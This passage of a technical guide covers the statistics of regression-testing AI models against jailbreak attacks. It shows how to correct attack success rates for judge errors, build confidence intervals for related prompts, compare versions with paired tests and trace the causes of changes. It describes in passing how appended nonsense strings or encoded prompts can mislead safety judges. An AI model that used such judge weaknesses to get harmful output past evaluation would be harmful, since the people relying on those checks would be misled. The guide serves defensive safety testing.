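The study covers three small models, two of them from 2023, and only 50 requests. It has no human reference labels, so except for the answers the researchers read, it shows that the judges disagree but not which one is right. Where an attack produced several answers, the judges did not always score the same one. Qwen3-30B also helped create some of the attacks it later judged, including the persuasive prompts. The researchers ran the full experiment only once, and they say the code for rescaling scores and selecting answers still needs checking.

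### From the reported rate to the true rate

With human labels, testers can estimate how often a judge is wrong and correct for it. Let a be the true share of harmful answers. The judge flags a share TPR of the harmful answers, which adds TPR·a to the reported rate. It also flags a share FPR of the harmless ones, which adds FPR·(1−a). On average, then,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot a + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-a)$$

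Solving for a gives the correction

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

Epidemiologists have used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that act as judges.

Microsoft publishes accuracy figures for PyRIT's judges. One judge uses GPT-5.4 to detect refusals and counts every other answer as a success. Its accuracy is 87.85%, its precision (the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful) is 0.8705, and its recall, or TPR, is 0.8796. Microsoft doesn't list the FPR, but the figures are consistent with a test on 191 harmful and 204 harmless answers. The judge would have caught 168 of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged 25 of the harmless ones, giving an FPR of about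 12%.

If those error rates carried over to a regression suite, a model that gave no harmful answers at all would show an ASR of about 12%. A reported 14% would mean

$$a = \frac{0.14-0.1225}{0.8796-0.1225} \approx 0.023$$

or about 2%. Roughly 12 of every 14 flagged answers would be false alarms, although the judge's published precision is 87%. Precision depends on how common harm is, and nearly half the answers in Microsoft's test were harmful.

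For this reason, multiplying an ASR by a published precision does not correct it. In the example, that would give 12% instead of 2%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) multiplies by a precision measured on answers from its own experiment. Even then, the multiplication removes false alarms but does not add the harmful answers that the judge missed.

The published error rates may not apply to a regression suite, where many answers are plain refusals and probably easier to judge than the answers in Microsoft's test. If the same judge's raw rate on such a suite were 2%, the formula would give a true rate of about −14%. A negative rate is impossible and usually means that the judge's FPR on the suite is much lower than the published one, and that the team needs labels for its own answers.

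### Uncertainty in the correction

The FPR of 12% comes from only 204 harmless answers, so it is uncertain, and dividing by TPR − FPR magnifies any error. Lee and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval that accounts for both the size of the suite and the number of human labels. For a reported 14% on 1,000 prompts, their formula gives an interval of zero to about 8% for the true rate. Sending 100,000 prompts would lower the upper end only to about 7%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the labels.

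More labels would help. When harm is rare, most of them should be on harmless answers, which are used to estimate the FPR. Under Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing a fixed budget, the team in this example should label about six harmless answers for each harmful one.

The correction fails when a judge flags harmful answers only slightly more often than harmless ones. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested four judges on 596 answers from HarmBench's validation set. Three people had labelled each answer, and Gao used the majority verdict. The published figures imply that 270 answers (45%) were harmful, and the FPRs and reported rates can be calculated from the same figures.

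| Judge | TPR | FPR | Reported ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini with a rubric | 65% | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B with a rubric | 17% | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B with a rubric | 6% | 1% | 3% |

The reported ASR for the same answers therefore ranged from 3% to 53%. The smallest Qwen model caught so few harmful answers that the correction would multiply any error in its reported rate by about 19. The three rubric judges were small models given one short set of instructions, so their low TPRs do not show that rubric judging in general is unreliable.

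The HarmBench classifier overstates the rate on this set by only eight points, but even a modest FPR can account for most of the reported rate when harm is rare. On a suite with a true rate of 2%, for example, the same error rates would produce a reported ASR of nearly 18%.

### When the judge errs differently on two versions

A regression test compares two versions, which helps if the judge makes the same errors on both. Subtracting one version's reported rate from the other's gives

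$$\mathrm{ASR}_B-\mathrm{ASR}_A = (\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})\,(a_B-a_A)$$

The judge's errors then shrink the gap but do not reverse it, as long as its TPR is higher than its FPR. With the GPT-5.4 judge's error rates, a true regression of two percentage points would appear as about 1.5 points.

If the judge's error rates differ between versions, the test can report a change when none has happened. This can occur even when the judge is equally accurate on both versions. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that each produce harmful answers half the time. The judge has an accuracy of 0.8 on both, yet it reports an average ASR of 0.46 for the first and 0.60 for the second. These figures imply a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. The judge misses more harmful answers from the first system and wrongly flags more harmless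 answers from the second, but accuracy counts both kinds of error together.

A judge's errors can also vary with the model being tested. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge and GPT-4 both often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for harm. The two judges rarely made such mistakes on other models.

Wan and colleagues found that whether Llama 3 looked safer or less safe than Llama 2 depended on the automated judge. By human labels, the two models had similar rates of harmful answers, 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. HarmBench's classifier showed a drop from 4.4% to 1.9%, largely because it missed 14 harmful answers from Llama 3 to misinformation requests. OpenAI Moderation showed a rise from 3.5% to 7.7% because it flagged 32 of Llama 3's refusals, most of them to requests about bombs or weapons.

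Converters can change the judge's error rates too. Chouldechova and colleagues note that attacks that append nonsense strings may lead models to invent irrelevant content, which common judges mistake for harmful help. A heavily encoded prompt could have the same effect. Schwinn and colleagues found that judges' accuracy varied with the model, the attack and the topic, and was often close to chance. However, their human labellers saw only answers that another judge had already flagged, which left out most of the easy refusals and made the task harder than judging a whole suite.

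Using one set of error rates to correct both model versions can make the comparison worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points better, but the judge's uncorrected grades put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge graded Qwen's answers much more accurately than Gemma's. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty but gave an interval more than 100 points wide.

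These tests measured knowledge rather than safety, but the formula is the same. Fiedler recommends calculating J = TPR − FPR for each model and comparing the two values before trusting any correction. A low J makes the estimate unstable, and a clear difference in J means the same error rates can't be used for both models. Similar J values don't guarantee that shared error rates are safe to use. On mathematics questions, the J values did not differ clearly and the models were almost tied, yet the shared correction put Gemma 5.7 or 8.9 points behind, depending on the judge.

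### Checking judges in PyRIT and garak

Both tools come with a way to compare their judges with labelled answers. For PyRIT, Microsoft's red team and outside experts spent months collecting and grading several hundred prompts and answers across many types of harm. According to Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics*, PyRIT runs a judge on these examples and stores the results under an identifier computed from the judge's model, instructions, temperature and other settings. Changing any setting creates a new identifier, so a team cannot accidentally attach old accuracy figures to a changed judge. PyRIT also repeats the evaluation when the files of labelled examples get a new version number.

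PyRIT prints a judge's accuracy figures, if any are available, next to the attack results. In one sample run, Microsoft switched to a GPT-4o judge that had no official evaluation, and PyRIT reported a success rate of 0% with a note that no accuracy figures existed. Accuracy can vary by subject. On a severity scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o's ratings differed from human ratings by an average of 0.16 for violence and 0.34 for exploits.

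garak calls its judges detectors. According to garak's *Detector Quality Metrics*, the labels for checking them come partly from people and partly from several language models. Model-written labels are cheap, but if a judge shares their blind spots, it will look more accurate than it is. With at least 50 labelled answers, garak also calculates a confidence interval by drawing 10,000 random resamples of them. Some detectors have no scores yet.

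Both tools rank judges by F1, which combines precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

F1 doesn't count the harmless answers a judge correctly passes, so choosing a judge by F1 can lead to the wrong choice when harm is rare. The top judge listed in *Scorer Metrics* is a GPT-4o refusal detector with an F1 of 0.85, which would count as excellent on garak's scale. Its figures imply that it catches 96% of harmful answers but flags 28% of harmless ones. Another GPT-4o judge, which checks whether the answer achieved the attacker's objective, has an F1 of only 0.78. It catches 70% of harmful answers and flags 8% of harmless ones. If 2% of a model's answers were actually harmful, the first judge would report about 30% and the second about 10%.

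For a regression suite, testers should therefore look up the detector's TPR and FPR. garak's results file lists the TPR, and the FPR is 1 minus the file's "pass recall", the share of harmless answers that the detector correctly passes.

### Labelling a sample by hand

A team can use published figures to choose a judge, but it should measure the error rates for a correction on answers from its own test. The team first fixes the judge's settings and writes down what counts as harmful. It then draws a separate sample of answers for each version and for each converter or group of similar converters. Two people label the answers independently, without knowing which version each answer came from, and settle disagreements by a rule agreed in advance.

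If the judge flags only a few answers, reviewers can read all of them and a random sample of the rest. Suppose the judge flags 30 of 1,000 answers, and reviewers find that 22 of them are harmful. They also read 194 of the 970 unflagged answers and find one that is harmful. Since they read one in five, they estimate that about five unflagged answers are harmful. That makes an estimated 27 harmful answers in total, or 2.7%, compared with the 3% the judge flagged. The judge's TPR is about 22/27, or 81%, and its FPR is about 8/973, or 0.8%.

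Reading only the flagged answers would have missed the other five. But that estimate is based on a single answer, and finding a second would have raised the corrected rate to 3.2%, so extra labelling should go to the unflagged answers.

The correction formula also requires false alarms as a share of harmless answers and misses as a share of harmful ones. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6%, based on 270 answers labelled by two experts. Those rates are shares of all 270 answers, or 10 and 26 mistakes. The published precision implies about 75 harmless and 195 harmful answers, so with the correct denominators both rates are about 13%.

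### Prediction-powered inference

Testers can also correct the reported rate without estimating the TPR and FPR. A method called prediction-powered inference (PPI) measures the judge's average error on a random sample and subtracts it from the result for the whole suite. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on evaluating AI systems, writes it as

$$\hat a_{\mathrm{PPI}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-J_i)$$

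Here Jᵢ is the judge's verdict on answer i, Yᵢ is the human label, N is the number of answers in the suite and n is the number in the labelled sample. Suppose the judge flags 14% of the suite as harmful. In the labelled sample, it flags 15% and people flag 3%. The judge overstates the rate by 12 points in the sample, so subtracting 12 points from 14% gives an estimate of 2% for the suite.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that with large samples PPI has less random error than the Rogan–Gladen formula, provided the labelled answers are a random sample of the same set. For a regression suite, though, both methods may be no more precise than the human labels alone. Suppose the true rate is 2%, the judge has the GPT-5.4 judge's error rates, and it has scored 1,200 answers, 200 of which people have also labelled. By Chen and colleagues'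 formulas, the standard error (the typical size of the random error) is about 3.4 percentage points for the Rogan–Gladen formula and 2.6 for PPI. With the 200 human labels alone, it is 1.0.

The judge's many false alarms add more noise than its extra verdicts remove. A variant, PPI++, gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are noisy, and here it produces a slightly more precise estimate than the human labels alone. Ordinary PPI would also be worthwhile with a better judge. If the judge caught 90% of harmful answers and flagged only 0.5% of harmless ones, PPI's standard error would fall to about 0.75 points.

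Lee and colleagues point out that PPI gives a biased estimate if a team reuses labels from an earlier release in which harm was more or less common. The Rogan–Gladen formula remains valid then, but only if the judge makes the same errors on the new version, and Fiedler's results show that this assumption can be risky. A team that can afford it should label new answers from every version and use PPI++ on random samples from each.

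The final report should give the judge's raw ASR and the corrected rate for each version, with the number of human labels, the TPR and FPR, and a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from labelling. Wan and colleagues also suggest checking whether a comparison holds under a second judge. If the two judges disagree about which version is worse, people should read the answers on which the judges differ.

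## Deciding whether the rate has changed, and why

Two versions of a model rarely get exactly the same ASR, even if nothing important has changed. *Enmo Safety* (2026) describes an automated system that proposes new instructions for a model and rejects any that raise its rate of unsafe answers. It rejected one instruction because a platform error had lost a single result, which raised the measured rate from one unsafe answer in 90 to one in 89. The system later accepted the instruction, which cut refusals of harmless requests from 33.3% to 26.7%. Testers need a way to tell such accidents from real regressions.

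### The interval around one rate

A confidence interval is a range of true rates that are compatible with a result. If testers repeated a test many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The most common formula assumes that the random error follows a bell curve. For a measured rate p̂ on n prompts, it is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

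*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this approach for evaluations with many questions, but the approach fails when the rate of harmful answers is near 0%. If none of 300 prompts gets a harmful answer, the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the test proved the model never gives one.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested several kinds of interval on simulated data with known true rates. With 100 questions, the bell-curve intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time instead of 95%. The simulated true rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, but safety results cluster near 0%, where these intervals are much less reliable. At a true ASR of 1%, a test of 100 prompts finds no harmful answer 37% of the time, and the interval then misses the true rate. The same happens with 1,000 prompts at a true rate of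 0.1%. The paper's full title advises against bell-curve intervals for fewer than a few hundred datapoints, but even a thousand prompts are too few when harmful answers are this rare.

The Wilson interval avoids the collapse by calculating the random error from each candidate rate p, not from the measured one. It includes every p for which

$$|\hat p - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval uses the exact probability of each possible count. It contains the true rate at least 95% of the time but is usually wider than necessary, so Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one.

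| Harmful answers | Bell curve | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 300 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.26% | 0% to 1.22% |
| 3 of 1,000 | −0.04% to 0.64% | 0.10% to 0.88% | 0.06% to 0.87% |
| 30 of 1,000 | 1.94% to 4.06% | 2.11% to 4.25% | 2.03% to 4.26% |

When a test finds no harmful answers, the rule of three gives an approximate upper limit on the true rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no harmful answers on n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Zero harmful answers in 300 prompts are therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. (The limit in the table is slightly higher because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.) To support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%, a team needs about 3,000 independent prompts with no harmful answers.

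### When prompts are related

These formulas assume that results are independent. A suite that sends every seed through many converters violates this assumption, because a model that refuses a request in one form is likely to refuse it in others.

Statisticians measure the resemblance with a correlation ρ. It is 0 if two variants of a seed are no more alike in their results than two unrelated prompts, and 1 if they always get the same result. With m variants of each seed, the design effect is

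$$\mathrm{deff} = 1+(m-1)\rho$$

The effective sample size is the number of requests divided by the design effect. Suppose a suite has 500 seeds with 20 variants each, or 10,000 requests, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 10,000 requests give about as much precision as 1,500 independent ones. At an ASR of 5%, accounting for this raises the standard error from 0.22 to 0.56 percentage points and widens the 95% interval from about 4.6%–5.4% to 3.9%–6.1%.

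Adding more variants per seed hardly helps, because here the effective sample can't exceed 1,667, the number of seeds divided by ρ. Using the same 10,000 requests for 2,000 seeds with five variants each would give an effective sample of about 4,500.

*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) expanded 200 HarmBench requests into 216,486 prompts in 60 languages. If ρ were 0.3 there too, those prompts would be equivalent to fewer than 700 independent ones for drawing conclusions about harmful requests in general. They would still be useful for finding the languages in which a model fails.

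The correlation varies so much between tests that each team has to estimate its own. Miller's figures for MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, imply a ρ of about 0.28, because allowing for related questions made the standard error 1.88 times as large. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found a correlation of 0.74 between mathematics problems made from the same template, but only about 0.03 between programming tasks from the same software project. A safety suite could fall anywhere in this range. Simple rewordings of a request probably resemble the template problems, while translations and ciphers may be less correlated because they also test reading ability.

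Testers can use the cluster bootstrap to allow for related prompts without calculating ρ. A program draws 500 seeds at random from the 500 in the suite, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and takes all 20 results for each seed it draws. It calculates the ASR, repeats the process a few thousand times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the ASRs.

The other method is a formula that Miller recommends, the clustered standard error. For n verdicts yᵢ with mean ȳ, grouped into seeds c, it is

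$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(y_i-\bar y)\Big)^2}$$

If the variants of a seed tend to fail together, their deviations from the mean add up in the inner sum instead of cancelling.

Inspect, a free evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), offers both methods. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*, users name the field that identifies related samples, and Inspect calculates a clustered standard error, a cluster bootstrap or a Wilson interval with an effective sample size. The documentation's example groups questions by category, but a regression suite should group them by seed because its mix of categories is fixed. When Qiu fixed the mix of subjects and difficulty levels in a mathematics test, intervals that ignored these groups were wide enough.

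Both methods need a reasonable number of seeds. With 100 problems from only ten templates, Qiu found that intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score 51% of the time. A bootstrap by template raised this only to 85%. Estimating ρ on separate questions and using it to widen the ordinary interval raised it to at least 93%. When a category has only a few seeds, a team can estimate ρ from the results of earlier releases and widen the interval in the same way.

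If no prompt fails, the clustered standard error is zero and every bootstrap sample has an ASR of zero. Testers can instead apply the rule of three to the number of seeds. If none of the 500 seeds produced a harmful answer in any variant, the upper limit is about 3/500, or 0.6%. A limit of 0.03% would require 10,000 independent requests.

Which kinds of noise a team has to count depends on what it wants to claim. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from a model's varying answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. If a team only wants to know whether a version has changed on its frozen suite, it needs to count only prediction noise, which is largely independent across requests. If it wants to claim that the new version is worse at refusing fraud requests in general, it has to count both kinds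 and treat the variants of a seed as related.

### Comparing two versions prompt by prompt

The Inspect documentation suggests checking whether the two versions' confidence intervals overlap, but this ignores the fact that both versions answered the same prompts. Suppose the old version gives harmful answers to 40 of 1,000 prompts and the new one to 55. The Wilson intervals are 3.0% to 5.4% and 4.2% to 7.1%. They overlap, so a tester using this check might conclude that the difference could be chance.

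| | New version: harmful | New version: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version: harmful | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Old version: safe | 25 | 935 | 960 |
| Total | 55 | 945 | 1,000 |

The two versions got the same verdict on 965 prompts, so the difference of 15 comes entirely from the 25 prompts that newly fail and the 10 that the new version fixed. McNemar's test uses only these 35. If the versions were equally safe, each changed verdict would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The p-value is the chance that 35 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 25 to 10, which is 0.017. Treating the two runs as independent samples would give a p-value of about 0.11, and most testers would dismiss the regression as noise.

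The same gain shows in the confidence interval. If b prompts newly fail and c are newly fixed, the estimated increase and its standard error are

$$\hat\Delta=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

In the example, the increase is 1.5 percentage points with a standard error of 0.59. The 95% interval is 0.3 to 2.7 points, compared with −0.4 to 3.4 for independent samples.

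*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends a one-sided version of the test, which counts only splits in the worse direction. This halves the p-value in the example to 0.008. A one-sided test is reasonable for regression testing, provided the team chooses it before seeing the results.

Their experiments also show why the direction of the changes matters more than how many there are. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on more than 25,000 questions, then repeated the run in four ways that should not have affected accuracy, such as on different hardware. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the scores changed anyway, but about equally in both directions, and the test flagged none of the four. Two lower-precision versions changed 8.7% and 9.0% of the scores, but the first was as accurate as the original, while the second lost 0.79 percentage points of accuracy, with a p-value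 of about 0.00002. A safety suite with a low ASR will usually have fewer changed verdicts.

When prompts are related, testers apply the cluster bootstrap or the clustered standard error to the differences between the two versions. If all 25 newly failing prompts were variants of two seeds, the new version would probably be worse on those two requests, but testers could conclude little about any others.

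### Several answers per prompt

McNemar's test uses one verdict per prompt and version. If testers collect several answers to each prompt, they can average the verdicts for each version and compare the averages. If a prompt gets three harmful answers out of ten from the old version and five out of ten from the new one, its difference is 0.2. The estimated change in ASR is the mean of these differences, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √n, where n is still the number of prompts. Miller warns against counting every answer as a separate observation, which would make the result look more precise than it is.

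A permutation test gives a p-value for such averages. For each prompt, a program swaps the two versions' averages with probability one half, and then it calculates the mean difference across all prompts. It repeats this many times, and the p-value is the share of repetitions in which the difference is at least as large as the observed difference. If several prompts come from one seed, the program should swap their averages together. Kübler and colleagues found that when each prompt has a single answer per version, this test gives almost the same p-values as McNemar's test.

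Wang, a researcher at Meta, shows how much averaging repeated answers can help. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half the problems have to differ by 11 percentage points before an ordinary comparison finds a significant difference. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and combining pairing with averaging over many answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. In most of the tests Wang examined, prediction noise was larger than data noise in paired comparisons, so averaging helped considerably.

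Averaging requires many more requests, however. In an example of Miller's with 198 questions, asking each question ten times instead of once reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. With the same number of requests, asking 1,980 different questions once each would reduce it to about 4.2 points by the same formula. New prompts are therefore the better use of requests if a team can write them and wants to generalise beyond its suite.

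Lowering the temperature also reduces variation, but Miller advises against lowering it for that purpose. Suppose an update raises a model's chance of starting a harmful answer to some prompt from 30% to 45%. At temperature zero, the model would refuse both before and after the update, because refusal remains more likely, so the test would miss the change.

### How large a change a test can detect

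The power of a test is its chance of detecting a change of a given size. Teams should calculate it before the run, and many aim for 80%. For two independent samples and a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of prompts that each version needs is

$$n=(1.96+0.84)^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Detecting a rise in the ASR from 2% to 3% takes about 3,800 independent prompts. A suite of 300 would reliably detect a rise from 2% only if the new rate were at least about 6.6%, so it can easily miss a doubling.

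Pairing reduces the requirement by an amount that depends on how many verdicts change. If f is the share of verdicts that change in either direction and δ is the rise in ASR, then

$$n\approx 7.85\;\frac{f-\delta^2}{\delta^2}$$

To detect the same one-point rise, a team needs about 1,600 prompts if 1.5% newly fail and 0.5% are newly fixed, but 3,100 if 2.5% newly fail and 1.5% are newly fixed. Running the old version twice gives the team a minimum value of f to plan for. If some prompts are related, the team multiplies the number of prompts by the design effect of the differences. With a design effect of 6.7, the 3,800 prompts needed for an unpaired comparison would become more than 25,000.

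Kübler and colleagues suggest removing questions whose scores are unlikely to change, since they take compute without affecting the test. They sent 12,032 questions to the original model ten times each and found 5,604 whose score never varied. The remaining questions accounted for 86% to 89% of the changes they later saw in two compressed versions of the model. A safety suite still needs some easy prompts, so it is reasonable to send the stable ones once and the borderline ones several times.

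### Testing many cells at once

A suite with 20 categories of harm and ten converters has 200 cells, one for each combination. If nothing has changed and a team tests every cell at the 5% level, it can expect about ten false alarms. McNemar's exact test will produce somewhat fewer, because a cell with fewer than six changed verdicts can't reach a two-sided p-value of 0.05, even if they all changed in the same direction. Even so, a report that lists only the significant cells will almost always contain some apparent regressions.

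The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 200 cells, a change in any one cell is significant only if its p-value is below 0.00025, which requires at least 13 newly failing prompts and no newly fixed ones. The correction prevents nearly all false alarms but also misses most real changes in small cells.

Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to combine results from many tasks into one decision. The pooled test adds up the changed verdicts from all tasks and applies McNemar's test once. It works best when a model has become slightly worse everywhere. The max-drop test finds the task with the strongest evidence of a decline and compares that evidence with the strongest that would arise by chance if every changed verdict were a coin toss. It is better at finding a regression confined to one task. Fisher's method combines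 the p-values of all tasks and falls between the two.

Fisher's method assumes that the tasks are independent, but cells that contain the same seeds in different encodings are not independent. The max-drop test has the same problem, but testers can solve it by tossing one coin per seed to decide whether to swap the versions in all of that seed's variants.

Testers can name a few main comparisons in advance, such as the total and each category of harm, and correct for the number of them. They can treat a significant result in any other comparison as a lead and send its prompts to both versions again. On average, fewer than one in ten false alarms will be significant again in the new answers.

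Checking the results during a run creates the same problem. A team that checks after every hundred prompts and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 has many chances of a false alarm. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often someone checks. They are wider than ordinary intervals for the same amount of data. Teams that don't need an early answer can fix the number of prompts and check only at the end.

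### Why "no significant change" does not mean "no worse"

A p-value above 0.05 can mean that the versions are equally safe or that the test was too small to tell. If a team releases every version that shows no significant regression, collecting less data therefore makes a less safe version more likely to pass.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The team first chooses a margin δ, the largest increase in ASR that it would accept; a later section discusses how to choose it. It then assumes that the new version is worse by at least δ and looks for evidence against this. At the 5% level, it may conclude that the version is not worse by as much as δ if

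$$\hat\Delta + 1.645\,\mathrm{SE} < \delta$$

The left side is the upper limit for the true increase. The table shows both tests applied to four possible results, with a margin of one percentage point.

| Prompts | Newly failing / newly fixed | Increase (points) | Upper limit (points) | Significant rise? | Shown to be within margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 / 2 | 0 | 1.6 | No | No |
| 1,000 | 10 / 10 | 0 | 0.7 | No | Yes |
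| 1,000 | 25 / 10 | 1.5 | 2.5 | Yes | No |
| 10,000 | 100 / 60 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Yes | Yes |

On 200 prompts, both versions have the same measured ASR, but the true increase could still be more than a percentage point. On 10,000 prompts, the new version is almost certainly worse, but by less than the team had decided to tolerate. When as few as four verdicts change, the upper limit on the increase is only rough, because bell-curve intervals are also unreliable for small paired samples, as Bowyer and colleagues found. If no prompt newly fails, the formula can give an upper limit of zero or less. The rule of three is safer in that case, and with 1,000 independent prompts it puts the limit at about 0.3 percentage points.

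*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) gives an example of how much the two rules can differ. A new model scores 20 points lower than the old one, with a tolerance of 5 points and a standard error of 10. A rule that blocks only significant harm releases this model 56% of the time, while a non-inferiority test releases it less than 0.1% of the time.

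They also simulated updates with 32 categories, one of which had become worse than the tolerance allowed. The rule that tests for significant harm released the update in 99.7% of trials, and the non-inferiority test released it in 2.6%. Few teams would worry about a decline this small, since it exceeded the tolerance of 2 points by only 0.2. But the simulation also shows that correcting for many comparisons can let more harmful updates through. With only one category, the first rule released the harmful update in 92.7% of trials. With more categories, the correction makes it harder to declare harm in any of them.

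A non-inferiority test needs no correction for the number of categories if every category has to pass. A category that is truly worse than the margin has at most a 5% chance of passing, so an update with such a category also has at most a 5% chance of passing. However, safe updates often fail. If a safe version had a 95% chance of passing in each of 32 independent categories, it would pass in all of them only 19% of the time. In a small experiment on recognising handwritten digits, the procedure kept the old model every time because there was too little data to certify a new one.

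Non-inferiority tests need a correction when a team tries many candidate versions. In another simulation, Zhang, Wu and Qian tested 100 unacceptable candidates on the same data and released any that passed. They released a bad candidate in 97.5% of trials without a correction and in 3.0% with one. A team that keeps adjusting a rejected version and retesting it on the same suite runs a similar risk.

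### Tracing the cause

A small p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it does not show that the model is responsible. When Kübler and colleagues tested a compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy fell from 57% to 18%. They loaded the same compressed model in different software and found a much smaller drop, which suggested a bug in the original serving software.

Missing results are the easiest thing to check. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* explains that Inspect excludes from the denominator any samples with errors or without a score, so testers should compare the number of scored results before comparing the rates. A paired test should include only prompts with a verdict for both versions, and testers should report how many prompts they left out.

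Testers can then change one thing at a time. Suppose the report on the last release gave an ASR of 2.5%, and the new version scores 5.5%. The 4.0% in the worked example above came from rerunning the old version today.

| Measurement on the same 1,000 prompts | ASR | Change (points) | Likely source of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, original report | 2.5% | | |
| Old version, stored answers, current judge | 3.6% | +1.1 | Judge |
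| Old version, rerun today | 4.0% | +0.4 | Serving, tools or chance |
| New version, old filter | 6.1% | +2.1 | Model |
| New version, new filter | 5.5% | −0.6 | Filter |

Only half of the apparent three-point rise comes from the new release. The stricter judge accounts for 1.1 points, and 0.4 may be noise. The rise would have been larger without the new release's improved filter. Each step in this breakdown needs its own paired test, and the share attributed to each step can depend on their order, since a filter may stop a different proportion of each model's answers.

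Inspect supports the second row with a command, listed in UK AISI's *Scoring*, that rescores stored logs. Rescoring removes the effect of changing the judge, but correcting for judge errors that differ between the versions still requires human labels.

If the provider has withdrawn the old version, the team can't run the third row, so it can't separate changes in serving from changes in the model. The team can partly compensate by including a third model in every test, preferably one with downloadable weights that it runs itself. If that model's ASR also rises, the testing tools or the judge have probably changed.

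If the rate rose only for encoded or translated prompts, the new version may just be better at reading them, so testers should repeat the decoding and harmless controls. A rise in a single category points to a specific gap, as with Mythos Preview's answers about drugs. If the rate rose in every category and the model also refuses fewer harmless requests, that suggests it has become more willing to answer in general.

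People should then read the answers whose verdicts changed; there are only 35 in the worked example. They may find that the judge misclassified a new style of refusal as help, that a filter no longer detects a certain phrase, or that most of the newly failing prompts share a topic. They should also read the answers to the newly passing prompts, because some may be nonsense or timeouts rather than refusals.

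As *RADE* points out, a count of changed outcomes can't detect a change in the content of answers whose outcome stayed the same. For example, both versions gave harmful answers to 30 prompts, but the new version's may be far more detailed. Balachandran proves that human labels are needed only where two models disagree, but the proof excludes open-ended answers scored by a judge. Two refusals or two harmful answers are rarely identical, so the judge may be wrong about one of them even when it gives both the same verdict. Testers should therefore also read the answers to those 30 prompts and to a random sample of the 935 that both versions appeared to handle safely.

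Finally, testers can send the 25 newly failing prompts to both versions again, perhaps 20 times each. Some will be borderline prompts that both versions fail occasionally, and that only the new version failed in the first run by chance. The prompts that the new version fails much more often than the old one are the most useful to developers trying to fix the regression.

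## What a low success rate says about safety in use

A new version may pass all the checks in the previous sections, giving almost no harmful answers and doing no worse than the old one, and still be unsafe in use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) lists three things needed to conclude that it is safe: enough prompts, prompts that resemble what people send in practice, and safe behaviour that extends beyond the exact prompts in the test. The third is the easiest to check, because testers can change the wording.

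### Different wording

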